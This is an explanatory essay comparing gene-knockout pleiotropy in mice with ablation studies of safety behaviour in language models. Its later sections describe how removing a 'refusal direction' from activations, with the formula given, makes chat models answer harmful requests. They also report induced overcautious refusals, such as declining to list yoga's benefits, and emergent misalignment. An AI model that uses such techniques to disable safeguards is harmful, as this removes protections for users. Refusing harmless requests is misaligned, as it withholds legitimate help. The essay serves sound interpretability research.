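# Whether safety behaviour in language models is localized or pleiotropic: what knockout experiments can show

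## What a knockout is, and what it means for safety behaviour to be localized or pleiotropic

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Before a company releases one as an assistant, it usually trains the model further to decline harmful requests and behave harmlessly in general. Nobody chooses where in the network the results of this training are stored. They might be confined to a small part that could be removed cleanly, or they might be so mixed with the model's other abilities that removing them changes a great deal else. To find out, researchers use ablation, which means they remove or neutralize a part of the model (a component) and observe how the model behaves without it. Geneticists have long done the same with genes, and their methods and vocabulary carry over to models fairly well.

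### One gene, several effects

In a gene knockout, researchers disable one gene completely to learn its function from what changes in the organism. They compare the knockout animal with ordinary animals of a similar genetic background, one phenotype at a time. A phenotype is any measurable trait, such as muscle mass or blood sugar after a fast. A gene that affects several distinct traits is pleiotropic.

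Myostatin is a protein that restrains muscle growth. In mice whose myostatin gene has been knocked out, many muscles have twice the normal mass. These mice are also much leaner than ordinary ones, and their metabolism differs. Guo, Jou and colleagues (2009), in *Myostatin Inhibition in Muscle, but Not Adipose Tissue, Decreases Fat Mass*, raised insulin to the same level in knockout and ordinary mice. To keep blood sugar steady, they had to infuse glucose almost three times as fast into the knockouts, a sign that insulin had a much stronger effect on them.

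So the gene is pleiotropic, but the knockout alone cannot show whether myostatin acts on fat directly, because other strains of mice with enlarged muscles also lose fat. Guo and colleagues therefore compared two further lines of mice. In one, a defective receptor blocked the myostatin signal mainly in fat. In the other, the same receptor blocked it in muscle. Blocking the signal in fat had no effect on body composition, weight gain or glucose tolerance. Blocking it in muscle increased muscle, reduced fat and improved control of blood sugar, as the knockout had. The change in muscle therefore caused the fat loss. Geneticists call this vertical pleiotropy, in which a gene affects one trait and that change affects a second. If myostatin had acted on muscle and fat separately, the pleiotropy would have been horizontal.

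The same ambiguity arises in models. Suppose an ablation stops a model from refusing and also lowers its score on an honesty test. The ablated component may have served both behaviours, or the model may now answer questions it would have refused, and give false answers to some of them.

### What one can remove from a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two basic kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers process information within each position.

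The smallest part a researcher can remove is a weight, a single number in one of the matrices that make up the layers. Even a small modern model has billions of weights. A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer, and it combines many weighted inputs into one output. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, each with its own pattern for drawing on earlier tokens. A researcher can also remove a whole layer.

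Two other candidates, directions and features, do not appear in the blueprint. The residual stream at any moment is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Directions in that space can have meaning. Removing a direction cancels the part of the activation that lies along it and leaves the rest unchanged. A direction is called a refusal direction if removing it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and many features have a meaning that people can put into words. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method with 30 million features.

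### Four things that "safety" runs together

People use the word "safety" for four things: whether a model recognizes that a request is harmful, whether it refuses the request, whether it could produce the harmful content if it didn't refuse, and whether it behaves harmlessly when there is nothing to refuse, for instance by giving sound advice on an ordinary medical question. An ablation can affect one of these without affecting the others.

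Recognition and refusal are easy to confuse because a model normally shows that it has recognized a harmful request by refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) distinguishes them by adding a question to harmless instructions about whether the instruction could cause harm, so that "No" meant harmless and "Certainly" meant harmful. Pushing the model's activations along a direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the team's online summary objected that answering "No" is not refusing, and the team granted that the refusal direction may work by eliciting refusing words rather than a decision to decline. This objection doesn't apply to the harmfulness result, because that intervention produced an affirmative answer, the opposite of a refusal.

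The ability to produce harmful content also seems to be separate. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed weights that support writing harmful answers. The models then wrote far fewer usable harmful answers, even with refusal also disabled. They could largely still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with the harmful ones, although they now tended to refuse these questions too, and the experimenters had to get past those refusals first.

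The fourth behaviour matters most clearly in emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after training a model on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice starts giving harmful answers to benign questions about other subjects. Refusing harmful requests does not prevent this, because the questions are benign. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce this misbehaviour, but removing a different small set of weights did. An experiment that measures only refusal rates therefore covers one of the four behaviours, even if the paper's title refers to safety in general.

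### Two questions in one

Whether safety behaviour is localized and whether it is pleiotropic are separate questions. A behaviour is localized if it depends mainly on a small, identifiable part of the model, and distributed if it depends on many components that each contribute a little. A component is pleiotropic if it serves several behaviours, and specific if it serves just one.

We can arrange knockout results in a grid with a row for every component and a column for every behaviour. Each cell records how much that behaviour changes when a researcher removes that component. Refusal is localized if its column contains only a few large numbers, and a component is pleiotropic if its row contains many. A localized behaviour can depend on a pleiotropic component, because the only large number in a column can be in a row full of large numbers.

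All four combinations seem to occur.

| | Components serve little else (specific) | Components serve several behaviours (pleiotropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Few components (localized) | Keeping track of "Dallas" in a question about state capitals | Writing coherent text at all, which the loss of one "super weight" can ruin |
| Many components (distributed) | Writing harmful answers in a safety-trained model, if one counts by layer | Recalling facts |

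The Dallas example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inhibiting a small group of "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. This was only one prompt, so the evidence of specificity is narrow. Orgad and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues' finding of super weights, individual weights whose removal wrecks a model's general functioning. Grammar provides a milder case of the same combination. For each of seven models, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units most involved in each of 67 grammatical phenomena, and reported that different kinds of agreement share units.

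The cases in the bottom row are harder to classify. When Orgad and colleagues applied their pruning method to factual knowledge as a control, they could not separate it from other abilities. This is good evidence of sharing, but it doesn't establish how many weights are involved, so "distributed" is only the likelier reading. Harmful answers are hard to classify for a different reason. The critical weights made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, but in a model with eight billion weights that is 40,000 to 80,000 of them. They are also scattered across many layers, whereas refusal depends on a short run of consecutive layers. The same behaviour is therefore localized by share of weights but distributed by layer, so a claim of localization means little unless it specifies the component being counted.

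The table leaves out refusal because where it belongs is in dispute. If refusal is localized and specific, anyone with access to the weights can remove it and leave the model otherwise unchanged. If it is localized and pleiotropic, removing it is just as easy but also changes other behaviour, possibly including harmless behaviour that nobody meant to change. If it is distributed, there is no single part to find.

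### Superposition

A component may serve several behaviours simply because the network has limited capacity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a model represents features of its input as directions. If feature *i* has direction W*ᵢ* and is active with strength x*ᵢ*, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all active features. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these to store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, because each active feature registers faintly as some of the others. When features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, two are seldom active at once, so there is little interference.

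Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

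The pentagon shows how this affects a knockout. If the two dimensions are two neurons, and one corner lies exactly along the first, silencing that neuron removes the feature at that corner. Its two neighbours, at 72 degrees, keep about 90% of their signal, and the two far corners, at 144 degrees, keep about 35%. (The share that survives is the squared sine of the angle.) Every feature loses signal, even if the five are unrelated. Removing the feature's direction instead of silencing the neuron would have the same effect, since the two operations are identical here. In a real model the space has thousands of dimensions and the overlaps can be far smaller.

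This is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The effects of ablating such a neuron would look pleiotropic, but whether they are depends on what the researcher meant to remove. If the researcher is studying the neuron itself, the pleiotropy is horizontal, because the neuron does serve all four functions. If the researcher meant to remove only the city-name feature and ablated the neuron to do so, the damage to dates is an off-target effect of an imprecise intervention, and the pleiotropy is spurious.

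Safety behaviour may not be entangled with everything else. Elhage and colleagues are unsure how far their toy results extend to real networks, and superposition works best for rare features. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions of their own. If this conjecture holds, we should expect pleiotropic neurons alongside comparatively specific safety directions.

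### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. The super weight experiment shows that a model cannot write without one particular weight, but it does not show that the ability to write is located in that weight. To test whether a component is sufficient, one adds it where it was absent and sees whether the behaviour appears.

In the best-known study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one direction from the activations of chat models and found that refusal of harmful requests fell sharply. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. They conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient, where "sufficient" means sufficient when the rest of the model is intact. Orgad and colleagues use a stricter test of sufficiency,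 keeping only the weights for harmful answers and setting all others to zero. This makes the model collapse, so they claim only that these weights are necessary. The two studies differ partly in their findings and partly in what they mean by "sufficient".

A negative result is also ambiguous. If a behaviour survives an ablation, the component may have been irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss (self-repair).

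Showing that one behaviour needs a component doesn't show whether a second behaviour needs it too, so researchers borrow the idea of dissociation from the study of brain injury. In a single dissociation, damage to component A impairs behaviour 1 and spares behaviour 2. In a double dissociation, damage to component B also impairs behaviour 2 and spares behaviour 1. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which injury to Broca's area impairs speech production and injury to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

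A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate modules because some behaviours are more fragile than others. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reviews simulations in which damage to a network with no separate module for irregular items destroyed its handling of those items before that of regular ones. Similarly, an ablation that ruins a model's long proofs but spares its small talk may have done only general damage.

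A double dissociation rules out that simple explanation, provided that each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks. Bullinaria warns that patient A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, while the same patient is ahead on both tasks. A single shared resource can produce this pattern if the tasks depend on it differently and one patient has more of it left. For a model, the test therefore requires comparing the two ablations on each behaviour, as well as the two behaviours within each ablation. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusing and producing harmful content, in which impairing either leaves the other intact.

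A double dissociation shows that two behaviours can fail separately, which can also happen in a distributed system without modules. The safest reading is therefore that it bears on specificity and leaves localization open. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that pronounced words by way of their meaning and had no separable components. Damage to this network produced a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria regards the disagreement with Plaut as largely one of terminology, but his own simulations also produced a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, from damage spread over a fully distributed network. *Systemic neuropsychology*, a 2026 paper, treats double dissociation as a possible result of reorganization after injury, which does not require modules.

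### Where the analogy with genes is weak

A language model has no natural unit equivalent to a gene, and the obvious candidates for knockout all have defects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that single layers are too coarse, since some representations seem to span more than one.

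*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the dictionaries produced by sparse autoencoders, which once looked like the remedy, are incomplete and that their entries are not atomic. A feature from a large dictionary often breaks down into a combination of features from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This is sensible, but it means that the researcher partly chooses the unit, and so partly determines how many behaviours each unit serves. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to the cells of an organism, but add that features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

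The analogy is also weak because the removal happens at a different stage. An ordinary knockout animal grows up without the gene, so the absence affects how its body develops, whereas an ablated model loses the component only after training.

Myostatin shows how much this can matter. Burgess, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Myostatin Depletion on Weight Gain, Hyperglycemia, and Hepatic Steatosis*, let mice grow normally for four months before disabling the gene. Muscle mass rose by about 30%; blocking myostatin this late produces only a quarter to a third of the gain from a lifelong knockout. The main abdominal fat pads were no smaller than in ordinary mice, on either a normal or a high-fat diet, although less fat is one of the clearest side effects of the lifelong knockout. Perhaps the muscle gain was too small to reduce fat, or perhaps the reduction depends on growing up without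 the gene.

Ablation resembles this adult knockout more than the lifelong one, but only loosely. The mice had about five months to adjust before the final measurements, whereas an ablated model's remaining weights don't change. The parts of the model that relied on the missing component keep running, but on inputs unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may come from the suddenness of the loss. The closest equivalent to a lifelong knockout is in the work on emergent misalignment, where Orgad and colleagues removed weights before giving the model its narrow training. Even that model had been through its main training with the weights in place.

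## What gene knockouts have shown about pleiotropy

Myostatin affects muscle, fat and metabolism, but one well-studied gene can't show how common such side effects are. Geneticists usually look for effects close to the one they first noticed. If a mutation causes heart disease, for instance, they mostly test the heart and blood vessels, as Zhang (2023) notes in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*. Counts of side effects made this way aren't comparable between genes. Measuring how widespread pleiotropy is requires disabling thousands of genes and testing every mutant in the same way.

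### The same tests for every mouse

Since 2011, the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium has been working to disable every protein-coding gene in the mouse, one gene per line of mice. *Advances in mouse genetics for the study of human disease* (Brown, 2021) describes the procedure. The consortium's research centres delete an essential piece near the start of the gene, so that it no longer produces a working protein. They confirm the change, breed mice that have no working copy of the gene, and put seven males and seven females through a fixed series of tests. These include tests of behaviour, heart function, metabolism, sight, hearing, blood chemistry and bone.

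*Pleiotropy data resource as a primer for investigating co-morbidities/multi-morbidities* (Muñoz-Fuentes, Haselimashhadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that each mouse yields about 153 measurements. The consortium compares them with the same measurements in unaltered mice and records a trait as affected only if the difference is significant at the 0.0001 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large at most once in 10,000 comparisons. If mice can't live without the gene, the consortium examines the embryos to learn when and how they die, and gives the adult tests to heterozygotes, which have one working copy and one disabled copy.

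Powell, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, counted the affected traits in 3,268 of these knockouts. They found that 11.3% differed from control mice on no measurement, 19.3% on one, and 69.4% on more than one. Most genes affected only a few traits, so the typical knockout is mildly pleiotropic.

Some independent evidence suggests that these counts reflect what the genes do. Powell and colleagues also estimated how strongly natural selection has acted against changes to each gene, by comparing the number of protein-altering variants in 67 wild mice with the number expected without selection. Genes that affected more traits in the laboratory tended to have fewer such variants in the wild, which would be surprising if the extra traits were mostly statistical noise.

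The 3,268 knockouts exclude every gene whose loss killed some or all of the mice before weaning. Of the 7,590 genes in the analysis by Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues, 24% were lethal when knocked out, and another 9% were subviable, meaning that only some of the mice died. Lethal genes could be called the most pleiotropic of all, because death affects every trait. Powell and colleagues classified 1,372 knockouts as lethal. Adding these to the 3,268 and counting them as pleiotropic raises the pleiotropic share from 69.4% to 78%.

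### What the counts depend on

The more things the consortium measures, the more effects it can find. Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues counted a gene as having no effect only if its knockout had gone through at least 13 test procedures. Of the 5,146 genes that qualified, 457 (about 9%) had no effect. Powell and colleagues required only five tests and found no effect for 11.3% of genes. The two analyses differ in other ways, but one would expect a lower percentage with more tests.

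The gap is larger among genes with at least one known effect. In the consortium's data, about 23% of these genes affect a single trait. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, used the Mouse Genome Database, which combines results from many sources, and found that only 12.5% of 12,834 genes affected a single category of trait. Their broad categories should have made single-category genes more common. Brown and Lad (2019), in *The dark genome and pleiotropy*, accept that every gene might prove pleiotropic with enough additional tests.

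The significance threshold matters at least as much. With 153 measurements and the conventional threshold of 0.05, a knockout that did nothing would show seven or eight differences by chance. At 0.0001, it would take about 65 such knockouts to produce one false difference. But the stricter threshold misses small real effects, especially with only 14 mice per line, which Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues describe as the minimum for detecting strong effects. It would be more accurate to say that the 11.3% had no strong effect on anything the consortium measured.

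Researchers also have to decide what counts as one trait. Zhang gives the example of a tree's height and twice its height, which are obviously the same trait. It is less clear whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms are one trait or two, or the lengths of the left arm and left leg. In practice, researchers count nearly everything they measure and merge only traits that are perfectly correlated. Categories can also overlap. In the mouse data, a white blood cell abnormality counts under both the blood and immune systems. Because of such overlaps, 139 of the 1,491 genes that affect a single trait appear to affect two or three body systems.

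The choice of which traits to count as independent can greatly change how much pleiotropy is found. Barbitoff and colleagues compare two analyses of data from the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health records. One analysis treated traits as independent if they belonged to different domains, and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. The other, by Barbitoff's own group, first merged correlated traits into clusters, and found pleiotropy in 5.4%. Both analyses used natural variation between people, where neighbouring variants are hard to tell apart, but researchers doing knockout studies have to make the same choice about traits.

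### Horizontal, vertical and spurious pleiotropy

A count of affected traits also doesn't distinguish between side effects that arise in different ways. The human gene *CRYAB* is active in both the eye and the heart, where its protein has apparently unrelated functions. Mutations that shorten the protein are associated with cataracts and heart muscle disease. Zhang uses this as an example of horizontal pleiotropy because neither condition leads to the other.

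The sickle-cell mutation is a case of vertical pleiotropy. It makes haemoglobin molecules link together when they give up their oxygen, which bends red blood cells into a sickle shape. These cells pass poorly through the smallest blood vessels, so organs and other tissues receive too little blood. A patient may have symptoms in many parts of the body, but they all follow from the one change in haemoglobin.

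When the chain of causes is unknown, Zhang suggests holding the first trait constant. Suppose a mutation raises the risk of high blood pressure and also shortens life. We can compare the life spans of mutants and non-mutants with similar blood pressure. The pleiotropy is vertical if the difference in life span disappears, horizontal if it stays the same, and a mix of the two if it only shrinks. This is a statistical version of Guo and colleagues' experiment, which blocked myostatin's signal in muscle and fat separately. The experiment is more convincing, because people with similar blood pressure may still differ in other ways that affect life span.

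*Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* describes another approach, using yeast. Cells in a clone are genetically identical, so if two features vary together within a clone, something other than genetic differences must link them. A genetic variant that shifts both features along this link acts vertically, and a variant that alters the link itself acts horizontally. The experimenters found many variants of both kinds. Zhang objects that the relationship between two traits is not the same as the relationship between a mutation's effects on them, which can differ from one mutation to another. If Zhang is right, the link within a clone makes vertical pleiotropy plausible for a given mutation but doesn't establish it.

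Spurious pleiotropy arises when the intervention hits more than its target. Hodgkin (1998), in *Seven types of pleiotropy*, calls it "artefactual" and gives the fruit-fly gene *claret* as an example. Some *claret* mutations change the colour of the eyes and also cause chromosomes to separate wrongly when the fly makes eggs or sperm. Most *claret* mutations change only eye colour. When researchers isolated the gene, they found the explanation next door: a neighbouring gene encodes a motor protein that chromosomes need in order to separate properly. The mutations with both effects were small deletions that damaged both genes. (Some older papers use "spurious" for what geneticists now call vertical pleiotropy, which is perfectly real.)

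One gene can show both real and spurious pleiotropy. The worm gene *unc-86* is active in 57 of the animal's 302 neurons, and losing it impairs touch, movement and egg-laying. Some *unc-86* mutations also disturb chromosome separation, but these again turned out to be deletions that extend into neighbouring genes. In both animals, the side effect was suspect because only some mutations of the gene caused it. An experimenter who had only one such mutation would have had no reason to doubt that the gene was responsible.

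Even real horizontal pleiotropy can come from a gene with a single molecular function. The yeast gene *HIS7* encodes an enzyme that carries out one chemical reaction, but the cell needs this reaction to make both the amino acid histidine and some of the building blocks of DNA. This seems to be the more common arrangement. Zhang and a colleague found that yeast genes with effects in many environments have no more molecular functions, on average, than genes with effects in few, but they take part in more biological processes.

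### Does every gene affect everything?

Geneticists have disagreed for decades about how far pleiotropy extends. Some hold that every gene affects every trait at least a little, a view called universal pleiotropy. They usually argue that all the genes in a cell draw on the same supply of raw materials and molecular machinery, so a change in one must slightly disturb the rest. Others favour modular pleiotropy, in which a gene affects a cluster of related traits and leaves most others alone.

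The best-known evidence for modular pleiotropy is a 2010 analysis by Wang, Liao and Zhang, which Zhang's review summarizes. They collected data from other researchers' experiments, which had disabled genes one at a time in yeast, worms and mice. In every dataset, most genes affected few traits and a few genes affected many, so a graph of the counts is L-shaped. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, dispute this reading and criticize each of the datasets below.

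| Data | Traits examined | Median number affected | Objection by Paaby and Rockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, cell shape | 279 | 7 | Omits deletions that kill the cell |
| Yeast, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 | A mutant that grows slowly everywhere counts as unaffected |
| Worm embryos | 44 | 4 | Another team counted more defects in the same data |
| Mice | 308 | 6 | Less systematic than the yeast and worm data |

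Omitting lethal deletions makes the most difference. If each of the 1,105 in the yeast collection counts as affecting every trait, the L-shaped distribution becomes U-shaped, with many genes at the low end and many at the maximum. (The analysis also left out genes with no detectable effect, which would make the low end taller still.) Zhang and Wagner replied that lethal deletions are uninformative because they can't contribute to evolution. *Pleiotropy* (Paaby and Rockman, 2013) answers that this is exactly why they matter, since they show pleiotropy constraining evolution. This is a fair point about evolution, but it is less persuasive about what genes do, because deleting a gene with only one function can still be lethal if the organism can't live without that function.

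Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the worm data. The experiments suppressed genes with RNA interference, which destroys a gene's messages but leaves the gene in place, and then looked for defects in the embryo's first cell divisions. Wang, Liao and Zhang counted 4.6 defects for the average gene and considered this low. Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, counted seven and concluded that pleiotropy is extensive. They proposed a picture between the two extremes, in which genes form partly overlapping modules and the pleiotropic genes connect them.

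Weak statistics could also produce an L. Paaby and Rockman cite work by Hill and another Zhang, who simulated genes with pervasive pleiotropy and showed that the 2010 method would still have found restricted pleiotropy. The yeast data help explain why. For most deletions, the effects on the 279 traits followed a bell curve centred near zero, and some deletions had much wider curves than others. If we measure each effect in standard deviations of the trait among ordinary cells and count only effects larger than 3, we would count fewer than one affected trait for a deletion whose effects have a standard deviation of 1, and about 37 for a deletion whose effects have a standard deviation of 2. With a cutoff of 2, the counts would be about 13 and nearly 90. So an L can appear even if every deletion affects every trait at least slightly. Part of the width is measurement error, so the bell curves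 don't prove that pleiotropy is universal. Zhang suggests that the width of the curve may be a better measure of pleiotropy than the number of traits past a cutoff.

Zhang objects to universal pleiotropy mainly because no study could refute it. If a study finds no effect, a defender can reply that the study was too small. Paaby and Rockman largely agree about the strict version, which they say "can be both true and inconsequential". They defend a weaker version, in which any gene may affect any trait and effect sizes, including zero, follow some distribution. Researchers can test this version against the modular view.

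Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether small effects matter, as *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* also concludes. Zhang's test for whether an effect matters to evolution is whether natural selection can act on it. Selection can do so only if the effect's influence on fitness is larger than the random drift of gene frequencies, which is about 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. If changing a trait by a fraction *E* changes fitness by *k* × *E*, the effect matters when *E* is greater than 1/(*k*Nₑ). With *k* at 0.1 and an effective population of one million, that threshold is 0.001% of the trait's normal value, which is too small for almost any laboratory test to detect. Conversely, a 1% change in an unimportant trait may be easy to measure but make no difference to evolution.

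The evidence that gene effects cluster is separate from the evidence that genes tend to affect few traits. Wang, Liao and Zhang drew networks linking each gene to the traits it affected, then rewired them at random while keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait. The real networks were more modular than the rewired ones by dozens of standard deviations, but the rewiring ignores correlations between traits. If a list includes several measures of cell size, deletions that change one will usually change the others, and the network will look modular for that reason alone.

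Reviewers disagree about how widespread pleiotropy is. Brown and Lad wrote in 2019 that the case for restricted pleiotropy had not become much stronger, while Barbitoff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent studies favour the modular view. Both could be right about part of the evidence, because large effects seem to cluster, while small ones may spread much more widely than any experiment has detected.

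### The same knockout in a different strain

All the consortium's mice have the same genetic background, an inbred strain called C57BL/6N, so a knockout mouse and its control differ in little except the missing gene. But Brown cautions that the same knockouts would probably reveal further effects in other strains.

A gene's effect depends on the organism's other genes. Suppose two genes produce proteins that can do the same job. In a strain with good versions of both, disabling one may do no visible harm because the other compensates. In a strain where the second gene works poorly, the same knockout could do severe harm. A finding of no effect, or of several side effects, therefore describes the gene in the strain tested.

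Strains can also differ in which side effects of a knockout occur together. Paaby and Rockman suggest that other genes can modify horizontal pleiotropy, in which a gene affects two traits by separate routes, more easily than vertical pleiotropy, in which it affects the second trait only by changing the first. With separate routes, a variant elsewhere in the genome may block one and leave the other open. So if a knockout has two effects in one strain but only one of them in another, this is some evidence that the effects were horizontal, though a variant could also break the link between the first trait and the second.

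The environment can also change a mutation's effects. Zhang cites work on yeast in which the growth medium influenced whether a mutation changed a population's maximum growth rate and final size in the same direction or in opposite ones. Brown also reports wide-ranging differences between male and female mice, which is one reason the consortium tests both.

### From mice to neural networks

If language models resemble mice in this respect, experimenters who test enough behaviours will find that most ablations with a noticeable effect change more than one. An ablation may seem to affect refusal alone only because few other behaviours were tested. Some ablations will break the model completely, as removing a super weight does, and these correspond to lethal knockouts. A study that discards them as failed runs will report less pleiotropy than one that keeps them. We should also expect side effects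 from the method of removal, like those of the *claret* deletions, and results that vary between models.

These results don't show how pleiotropic a language model's components are. The 69.4% figure comes from a particular set of tests on mouse genes, and there is no reason to expect the same share among attention heads or directions. Modularity may not carry over either. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* describes simulated networks of numerical weights that evolved by mutation and selection. Of 1,368 such networks, 1,296 became more modular than chance would explain, and mutations with restricted effects drove the growth in complexity. These networks are the closest thing to a neural network in the genetic evidence, but language models don't learn by mutation and selection. In evolution, a mutation that improves one trait and damages five others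 tends to die out, which favours mutations with limited effects. Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so damage in one place can be offset elsewhere in the same step, and the pressure towards modularity may be weaker.

Knockout effects can be measured more precisely in models than in mice. An experimenter can run the same model on the same text with and without a component and compare the probabilities it assigns to each next word, with almost no measurement error. Removing nearly any weight will change nearly all of these probabilities by a tiny amount. Universal pleiotropy in the strict sense is therefore close to trivially true of a neural network, and the useful question is how large the effects are. Geneticists can use natural selection to decide which small effects matter, but models have no such standard, so the experimenter has to decide how large a change in honesty,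 for example, should count as a side effect.

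## Removing directions from activations: whether refusal is one thing or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of chat models that had refused nearly every harmful request, and the models began to answer. This effect is large enough to count under any reasonable threshold, and the view that refusal is localized comes mainly from this experiment. Later studies also find that directions of this kind control refusal, but they have identified further directions with the same effect, differences between refusals made for different reasons, and a separate signal for harm.

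### One direction in thirteen models

The 13 models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights, came from five families, and had learned to refuse through different kinds of training. For each model, Arditi and colleagues averaged the residual stream over a set of harmful requests and subtracted its average over a set of harmless ones. This "difference of means" points from where harmless requests tend to lie towards where harmful ones do.

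To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x is the amount of the activation that lies along it.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the average activation was (10, 5) on harmful requests and (7, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 units along r̂, and the harmless average has 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Removing this component subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) from the harmful average and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) from the harmless one. Both become (4, −3), so the difference between the averages is no longer available to later layers. To induce refusal, one instead adds the original difference to the harmless average, which gives (7, 1) + (3, 4) =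 (10, 5), the harmful average.

In the example, ablation also changes the model's activations on harmless requests, whose average component along r̂ drops from 5 units to 0. Any part of the network that relied on those 5 units may then behave differently. Removing the direction is therefore not the same as making a harmful request look harmless, which would mean setting its component along r̂ to about 5 rather than 0.

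To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the experimenters removed it throughout the network and gave each model 100 harmful instructions. They checked each response for stock refusal phrases and also used a classifier to judge whether it was harmful, because a damaged model might neither refuse nor give a usable answer. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on most other tests, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused many of these. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

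Subtracting average activations gives a different direction at each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. A search that favours directions with few side effects will tend to find one, so the result is good evidence that a fairly specific refusal direction exists in each model, but it doesn't show that the components of refusal are specific in general. They regard the paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find such directions.

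One of their results suggests that the direction isn't the whole refusal mechanism, even for harmful requests. Llama 2's default system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation, includes safety guidelines. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without this prompt and 22.6% with it. Adding the prompt lowered the rate from 62.9% to 4.4% in the largest Llama 2 model but made little difference in the Qwen models. Evidently, written instructions can still make Llama 2 refuse without this direction. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompt only partly explained why the two families differed.

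The team also acknowledged that they didn't know what the direction represents. They named it the refusal direction for its effect, but wrote that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something that people can't easily put into words. If it represents harm, a model without it answers because it no longer detects that the request is harmful. If it represents only the decision to refuse, the model may still detect the harm and answer anyway.

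### Recognizing harm and refusing

Models sometimes accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and these mistakes help to separate these possibilities. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting tokens after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted looked like other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they looked like accepted harmless ones. Harmless requests that the model refused looked like other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but like refused harmful ones by the end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse it.

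In the earlier test, which asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm, pushing activations along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged. This counts against the idea that the model changed its assessment of the harm between the two places. The result depends partly on the format, since the question told the model which two words to choose from. When a reader asked what would happen if the question didn't specify the words, Zhao and colleagues replied that the results would be mixed, and that the model might sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer.

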